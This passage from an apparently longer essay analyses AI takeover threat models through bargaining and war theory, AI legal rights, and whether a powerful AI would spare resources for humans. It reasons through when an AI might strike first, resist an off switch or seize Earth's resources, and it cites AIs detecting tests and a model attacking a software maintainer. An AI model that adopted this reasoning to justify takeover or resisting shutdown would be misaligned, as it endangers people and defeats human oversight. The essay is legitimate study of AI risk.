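As on the frontier, overconfidence can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons, for example, would not harm a computer. Either side might bluff, and humans might put their own chance of winning at 100 percent because they are sure AI will always be a docile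 tool. Judging what an AI would do is even harder when it can recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's simulation.

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fight if one of them is getting stronger. In an invented example, humans and an AI divide 100 units in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round destroys 20 percent of the units in both. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10 percent chance in the second.

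- **War now** gives humans 0.9 × 160 = 144 on average.
- **Peace now** gives them at most 100 in the first round, even if the AI lets them have everything. In the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from war, so it would leave humans at most 28. Their total is at most 128.

Humans therefore do better by attacking at once. The AI would promise them 150 over the two rounds to avoid a war it would probably lose, but humans couldn't trust it to keep that promise once it was stronger. Goldstein compares the humans' attack with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. If the AI expected humans to reason this way, it might strike first.

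Gradual change leaves time to renegotiate, but AI abilities can jump suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Some deals would also change which side was stronger. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who let an AI improve itself. Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

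Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies have often spared cities or avoided poison gas because they expected the enemy to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests, among other things, giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could at least be fought over a border.

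### Would legal rights make peace worthwhile?

Salib and Goldstein use a game to model the danger when humans and AI are roughly equal in power. Each side can attack, trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

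If humans attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 for attacking and nothing for holding back. If humans hold back, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

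One remedy would be to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while still making them work for humans. If this moved 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to an obedient AI, the AI would get more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500. But the remedy would fail if an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, because they would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient and would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would give up some of their gains with every protection they honoured.

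Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs some of the rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A treaty against attacking would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade earns each side 3 units, so 1,667 trades earn each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would. Salib said in an interview for AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that the present system, which makes AIs property, probably increases the risk of catastrophe.

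There is some human evidence that trade favours peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But in both cases, neither side was about to become vastly stronger than the other.

Peace in the model also depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein say that if future trades counted for less, peace would take more trades to become worthwhile, but if they counted for too little, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade counted for 0.1 percent less than the one before, perhaps because the partnership might end, an endless series would be worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the payoff from a successful attack. Larger gains from each trade would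 solve this problem, but the model doesn't show how large the real gains would be.

Even when both sides would do better with peace, each may attack because it expects the other to. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should cooperate only if it is 99.9 percent sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs rights early, while humans could still exploit them. Humans would then be giving up an advantage, so the AIs would have reason to believe their restraint is sincere. *Consider granting AIs freedom* supports a similar policy but concedes that it looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

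The more serious objection is that an AI with property could use it to become too strong to need peace. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would punish violations by taking away the AI's money or rights. This could work while humans were strong enough to enforce it. But Goldstein writes in his paper on war that "no obvious compromise is possible" on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power towards the AI.

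### What strength does to the cost of trust

The threshold used earlier for wary human groups, G / (G + L), also applies to an AI deciding whether to trust humans. G is the AI's gain from cooperating with humans, and L is its loss if humans it trusted turn on it. The numbers are again made up.

| The AI's position | L | G | Exclude humans when the chance of hostility exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | 100 | 5 | 5% |
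| Far stronger, humans still useful | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Far stronger, humans almost useless | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

As the AI grows stronger, it becomes far more tolerant of humans as long as they stay useful. If they become almost useless, it ends up less tolerant than it was when the two were equally strong, because even a small nuisance is then worth avoiding. This happens even though humans can now do it only a hundredth of the harm they could before.

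The threshold depends on how L compares with G. If the possible loss fell to 0.0001 while humans were still worth 0.01, the threshold would rise to 99 percent. An AI in almost no danger would have no reason to exclude humans out of fear, but it would also gain almost nothing by helping them or by leaving them what they need.

G can include anything the AI values, so it doesn't have to come from human work. An AI that valued human lives at 5 for their own sake would keep the 83 percent threshold even if humans could do nothing for it. Safety therefore favours inclusion only while humans remain useful or the AI cares about them.

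### Do only the dangerous get moral standing?

An opposite view is that humans would be worse off if they were harmless. *On safety of being a moral patient of ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people give moral standing to a being only if they can see it as a potential threat. The post notes that owners who love their cats still castrate them, which they might not do if they feared revenge. If an AI's morality worked this way, it would care about humans only if they seemed dangerous, and the post expresses doubt that making humans seem dangerous would be safe.

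A commenter replied that Native Americans threatened the people who forced them onto reservations but don't threaten modern Americans, who show them more moral concern. The author answered that Native Americans could still cause trouble if provoked, and that anyone who hurt a baby would have to face other adults. By this reasoning, almost any being that somebody cares about counts as a threat, so the theory explains very little. Even this broad version has trouble explaining why laying hens have been given bigger cages in several places.

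There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a group gets better terms when it can retaliate. A. Philip Randolph's threat to march on Washington won such terms in 1941. This is compatible with the view that threats narrow moral concern, because the two claims are about different kinds of threat. If humans might attack an AI however it treated them, L would be higher and trusting them would be more dangerous, whereas if they would attack only in retaliation, the AI would have more to lose by excluding them. If the AI would lose R from their retaliation, the threshold becomes (G + R) / (G + R + L). With L at 1, G at 0.01 and R at 5, it is 83 percent, the same as when humans were useful.

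Salib and Goldstein propose that humans could build a system to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt humans. The system wouldn't have to work every time to make attacking humans too risky for the AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that an AI's main reason to take over would be humans' ability to turn it off. The law should therefore give an AI ownership of its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

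Each proposal deals with a danger that the other leaves in place. An AI has nothing to fear from breaking a deal if humans can't hurt it, but it has a reason to strike first if they can destroy it at any time. The safest threat would be one that humans could carry out only after the AI attacked, and the AI would have to be able to verify this limit. Nobody has shown how to build such a system, and an off switch or chip-destroying device would usually work as well for a surprise attack on the AI as for retaliation.

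### Would an AI see threats that weren't there?

A far more capable AI would probably misjudge dangers less often than people or today's models do, but it would still act on false alarms. At rough parity, where the threshold for acting against humans is 5 percent, an AI that correctly put the chance of a human attack at 10 percent would act, even though humans would probably not attack.

The real odds might also be high. Goldstein suggests that politicians could blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract voters, and that people may treat AIs as an outgroup whose suffering they enjoy. AIs could also make decisions so quickly that humans would have to respond in a hurry, making mistakes more likely. In these cases humans would be the ones misjudging the threat, and their reaction would then be a real threat to the AI.

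### After the AI has won

Most of this reasoning would no longer protect humans once an AI was far stronger than them. Goldstein says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, it could expect to get about 98 percent of them by fighting. Humans could still bargain, but for no more than about 2 percent. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to such an AI.

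They think that point may be a long way off because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing so would lose her $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to look after its computers, even if it could do the job better, to save its computing time for mathematics.

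The argument fails if humans use up the resource the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so keeping them alive wouldn't worsen an AI's chip shortage. But they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) notes the same exception. It also argues that the partnership would be unlikely to last, because humans would become less useful and because a party gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

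Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Horses could still do some work after tractors arrived, but not enough to pay for feeding millions of them. Comparative advantage doesn't even guarantee that workers will be paid. American planters needed workers and enslaved them, and an AI that needed human labour might find force cheaper than wages.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that taking property by force is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone then fears being next. This reason for restraint does not depend on human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he contrasts it with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which assumes that AIs will still want to employ people. His argument requires many AIs, since a single dominant one would have nobody to fear, and they must see the seizure of human property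 as a danger to their own. White settlers in Georgia, for example, took Cherokee land but continued to respect one another's deeds, because they considered the Cherokee a separate case.

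## Would a powerful AI have resources to spare for humans?

An AI with nothing to fear from humans might still want the sunlight, land and matter they live on. It would then relate to them as Georgia's settlers did to the Cherokee, whose land they wanted. Many people doubt this would happen, because space holds far more energy and matter than Earth does. But those resources are abundant only if there is more of them than anyone wants, as Hume noted about land.

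### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Suppose an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap so that light could still reach Earth. The Sun's light spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, D, and Earth blocks a disc of its own radius, R. The share that falls on Earth is therefore

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)².

With R at 6.37 million metres and D at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

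Keeping people alive might take much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, so feeding everyone would take more sunlight than this, but still a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

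Sparing humans seems to take more resources if the AI wants the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an AI would need mass to build computers. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to light Earth some other way. But by a rough calculation, keeping Earth as bright as it is now for a billion years would take only a few trillionths of the energy that the Sun's hydrogen could release through fusion.

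Sparing humans may set an AI back more through delay than through lost sunlight. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping the planet liveable would slow an AI down by about a month, which is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. He estimated that killing humans could increase an AI's total resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

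These figures describe an AI that has already spread beyond Earth. At the start, all its mines and factories would be on Earth, where people live, and Earth's resources would be nearly all it had.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* They distinguish goals that can be satisfied from goals that always gain from more. The need for oxygen is the first kind. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stock of oxygen at home. The desire for wealth is usually the second kind, since most people who have plenty would take more if it were easy to get.

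Whether an AI would lose less value by sparing Earth as it gains resources depends on how it values additional resources. The table shows how much value three hypothetical AIs would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. A loss of 1 equals the value of a whole Sun for the AI that values every star equally, and the value of multiplying its resources by about 2.7 for the AI that values every doubling equally.

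| What the AI controls | Values every star equally | Values every doubling equally | Wants only one power plant's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| 1,000 Suns | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| 100 billion Suns (roughly a galaxy) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 |

If an AI values each additional star as much as the last, leaving Earth to humans is the same loss to it however much it owns, so abundance doesn't make it more generous. If it instead values each doubling of its resources equally, that loss becomes very small as its resources grow, and wealth has the effect that the luxury-good hypothesis predicts. But the loss never reaches zero, so the AI would still need some reason to accept it.

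A real AI would probably have many goals. If it could satisfy 99 of them and always gained from pursuing the hundredth further, it would put all its remaining resources into the hundredth. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a modest goal can absorb endless resources. For example, an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could keep checking the paint and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

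An AI might also be too easygoing to seek unlimited resources. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI. If OpenAI built one that went to live in the woods with a solar panel, it would call the project a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve harder problems also tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and got the answer. Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer two years later came from similar persistence. This is good evidence that developers select for determination within a task, but it doesn't show that a determined AI will want unlimited resources once the task is over.

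Vallstrom (2026) is more hopeful in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so a rich person gives up little well-being by sharing, and the people they help may later help them. Vallstrom argues that very advanced AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate. They might also have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which could explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

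But we can infer little about what an AI would value from findings about human well-being, and sharing of this kind benefits the giver only if the other side can return the favour. Some of Vallstrom's evidence is also mixed. Wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, but players in dictator games offered a smaller share when the sum was larger.

Developers may be able to choose which goals an AI has, or at least which ones it can satisfy without conflict. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers find out what unintended things an AI wants and grant those that take few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining them. If an AI wanted high scores from a grader, for example, developers could provide them using almost no resources.

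Suppose that such an AI would get 99 percent of the most it could want by cooperating if developers keep their promise, and that it is 95 percent sure they will. If a failed takeover would get it nothing, it should attempt one only when its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent.

Redwood Research accepts that this would not restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, since its chance of success could be higher than that. The policy could also backfire if an AI had both ambitious goals and goals that need few resources, because satisfying the latter would leave it free to concentrate on the ambitious ones. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a related proposal in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He wants developers to train AIs to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work and give them contracts they can trust. Such an AI would prefer a safe income to a risky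 attempt to take over, but its aversion to risk would no longer deter it once it was sure to succeed.

### A small gift from a rich owner

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he gave away $77 at a time for random purposes, he would be broke after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

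Humans might offer to buy the sunlight, but the AI would agree only if what humans made with it were worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if that were so.

The comparison convincingly shows that a large fortune is not in itself a reason to give, but it is a poorer guide to how likely a gift is. If everyone on Earth asked Arnault for $77, he would need more than $600 billion, so he would have to refuse most of them. An AI that controlled the solar system would have only one inhabited planet to consider. Yudkowsky also accepts that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. If sparing humans would take so small a share of an AI's resources, the AI would need to want it only very slightly.

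### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano thinks a powerful AI might spare some resources for humans. He argued in an exchange with Soares that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protect them. Anyone who is sure that an AI wouldn't give humans even a trillionth of its resources must therefore be sure that it would be at least a million times less kind than people are. For scale, a trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year.

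His argument relies on preferences being messy. Training might leave an AI with many weak preferences, and only one of them has to favour the people who made it. Models also learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating users well. Training would do little to select against a concern that takes so few resources to satisfy.

Yudkowsky argued that human kindness depends on several accidents, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. Christiano answered that if ten different things made humans kinder, other minds would probably have some such causes too. But he accepted that AI might differ because evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness got in the way during training, it might eventually disappear.

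Soares doubted that an AI's slight concern for humans would be enough to give them a good life. He thought people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship instead of simply fulfilling its wishes. An AI with a weak preference about humans might similarly alter them to suit its tastes, or grant them wishes that ruined them. Christiano replied that someone who is kind in the ordinary sense notices when creatures hate the help they are getting and tries something else.

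The two ended up closer than they started. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans and warp them. Christiano has the better case against near-certainty, because humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, have a little of this kindness. But one species is weak evidence about minds that come from a very different process.

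Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement. They give examples of an AI that cares about humans slightly but in the wrong way:

- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, even as people grow wiser.
- It treats all animals as nearly equal and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous.
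- It stores human minds in a simulation, and the first people to master the simulation become permanent dictators.

They compare such an AI to nature lovers who would remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They mean it the way someone would mean "You'll die!" when shouting it to a friend about to drink poison.

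80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists some of the main replies to the book. MacAskill objects to its comparison between training and evolution, arguing that developers can observe and correct an AI in ways that evolution could not with humans. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the story is unfalsifiable, because its believers don't count good behaviour by current models against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still be safe if it reliably followed instructions in the situations that mattered.

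Shortly before the book came out, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that small departures from what developers want could become large ones as an AI grew more capable. The complaint about unfalsifiability partly applies to this claim, because nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist yet. But Mythos 5 attacked a maintainer after correctly answering that an attack would harm a real person, so kind answers are already an imperfect guide to how an AI will act. The list of bad outcomes shows many ways slight concern could go wrong, but not how often it would.

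### How competition could use up the surplus

Christiano thinks humans are more likely to die because AIs fight one another than because a single AI is indifferent. If sparing humans delayed AIs by a few days, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but in a war that delay could decide which of them got most of the resources. An AI that would rather spare people might take what they need to live because its rivals would otherwise take it first. Soares disagrees because he expects one AI to get so far ahead that any struggle over resources would be short.

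The economist Robin Hanson describes a slower danger in his 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time". He argued that people today are rich only because incomes have lately grown faster than the population. This can't last, because if total income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Groups that reproduced quickly would eventually outgrow the economy, leaving most of our descendants with just enough to live on. Hanson calls our era a dream time because people can still have beliefs and habits that don't help them compete. He still used the phrase in *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview in The Generalist.

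Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Digital minds could reach the limit of their resources much sooner than people. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that factories could copy a working mind as fast as their owners liked, until there were so many copies that wages fell almost to subsistence. Even if such minds filled a galaxy and had enormous wealth in total, they would need all of it to sustain themselves.

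Small differences in growth can also matter a great deal. Suppose two AI populations start out equal, but one grows by 10 percent a period and the other by 9.9 percent because it spends a little of its income on something else.

| Periods | Slower population's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

After 1,000 periods, the slower population is about 0.40 times the size of the faster one, since (1.099 / 1.1)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40, and makes up about 29% of the total. It has still grown enormously, so its smaller share harms it only if the two compete for the same limited resources or the larger one attacks.

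But a generous AI could spare Earth by giving up far less than a hundredth of its growth. If it gave up 4.5 parts in ten billion, competition would reduce its share very slowly, taking about 22 billion periods to bring it down to 29 percent.

A delay at the beginning reduces an AI's share much more. An AI that started growing ten periods after its rival would have only 28 percent of the total from then on, even if both grew equally fast. The greatest danger from competition therefore comes early, when Earth is the main thing AIs have to compete for.

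In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separated two problems. Sometimes competition leaves everyone worse off, as when two countries spend heavily on weapons that cancel each other out. Both would like to stop, so an agreement could help them. In other cases, good values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to spread and consume as fast as possible, so they would have no reason to accept a deal to slow down.

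A patient AI might avoid the handicap by growing as ruthlessly as its rivals and later using the resources it gained for what it valued. This works for goals that can wait, such as building monuments or creating happy minds in the distant future, but less well for keeping humans alive, since they need food and a liveable planet in the meantime. Carlsmith lists the need to protect fragile humans among the weaknesses that good values might bring.

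A single dominant AI, or an agreement its members could enforce, would stop the race. Hanson (2008) argued that how our descendants use resources depends on how strongly they coordinate. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he allowed that a universe-spanning government with strong regulation could prevent the subsistence he forecast. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to his blog posts, opens with six ways to escape subsistence and warns against treating any forecast so distant as inevitable. Carlsmith adds that strong defences would help slow growers keep what they had, though nobody knows whether defence would be easier than attack in space.

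Stopping the race would preserve the surplus, but somebody would still have to want to share it. It could also remove another protection, because Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property holds only if there are many AIs, each afraid of being robbed next. If one AI ruled, humans would escape competition but depend entirely on what that AI wanted.

### Does greater intelligence bring better treatment?

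The economist Scott Sumner is cautiously optimistic about what a very intelligent AI would want. In a 2025 conversation with Soares at LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers, he described a pattern in which agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, replied by splitting this into two claims. The first is that cooperative beings with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world, which he considers more than 90 percent likely. The second is that these beings will cooperate with humans, and he finds the evidence for this much weaker.

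McCluskey's examples are cats and chickens. He sees no sign that, as people become more intelligent, they treat either animal better, and he thinks that cost and, to a lesser extent, wealth matter more. Whether AIs include humans may therefore depend on how much trouble humans are to deal with and on whether the AIs have altruistic goals. He also notes that parents in recent decades have given children less freedom to wander, almost as if they were zoo animals, and he can imagine an AI keeping humans safe in the same way.

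The same people keep cats and chickens, so their own intelligence can't explain why they pamper the cats and confine the chickens. A better explanation is that they want company from cats and food from chickens.

The comparison doesn't refute Sumner, because societies became richer, safer and better educated at about the same time, which makes the effects of knowledge hard to separate from those of wealth. Better reasoning did help abolitionists argue that their neighbours' own principles applied to Africans. But such an argument can persuade only someone who already holds principles that cover the outsider, and an AI might not hold any that cover humans.

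One reader of McCluskey's post thought even his weak reassurance was too optimistic. People share an evolutionary history with animals and grow up with stories about them, and the reader doubted that an AI would have a similar bond with humans. It is less clear that models that learn from human writing would lack such a bond, because that writing contains more about people than about anything else.

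### When humans count but others count more

An AI could give humans moral standing and still sacrifice them for beings it valued more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways this might be justified. A being might have vastly more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for joy. It might have an important capacity that humans can't even imagine, as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count as one individual or several. If an AI can split into a hundred copies and merge again, it isn't obvious whether it deserves as much consideration as one person, a hundred people or some number in between.

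Schwitzgebel also replies to the first of these. People don't usually think that someone who feels joy and pain more strongly, or who reasons better, deserves more consideration. Perhaps everyone above a certain threshold has full moral standing, in which case even a superhuman AI would be our moral equal.

An AI that gave humans the same moral weight as other minds might still take their resources if those minds far outnumbered them. Suppose an AI could run a mind with full moral standing on 100 watts, as a human body does. The sunlight that reaches Earth could then support about 1.7 quadrillion of these minds, more than 200,000 for every living person. An AI that wanted as many good lives as possible might decide to use Earth to run these minds, and humans would lose their planet despite being inside the AI's moral circle.

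This reasoning gives minds that don't exist yet the same claim as people already alive. Most people reject that, and would not kill a family to make room for a larger one. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, suspects he would give no special weight to beings alive now after long reflection. He expects an AI's idea of kindness to change at least as unpredictably. Christiano doubts humans would give up nearly all their concern for existing creatures, however long they thought about it.

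Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they could love strange artificial minds. They object that an AI built in a hurry would probably fill the universe with things of no value to anyone else. But humans could lose out even if the new minds were happy and admirable. To be safe from an AI that compared the total welfare of each group, humans would need a claim that larger numbers could not override, such as a right to keep the planet they already live on.
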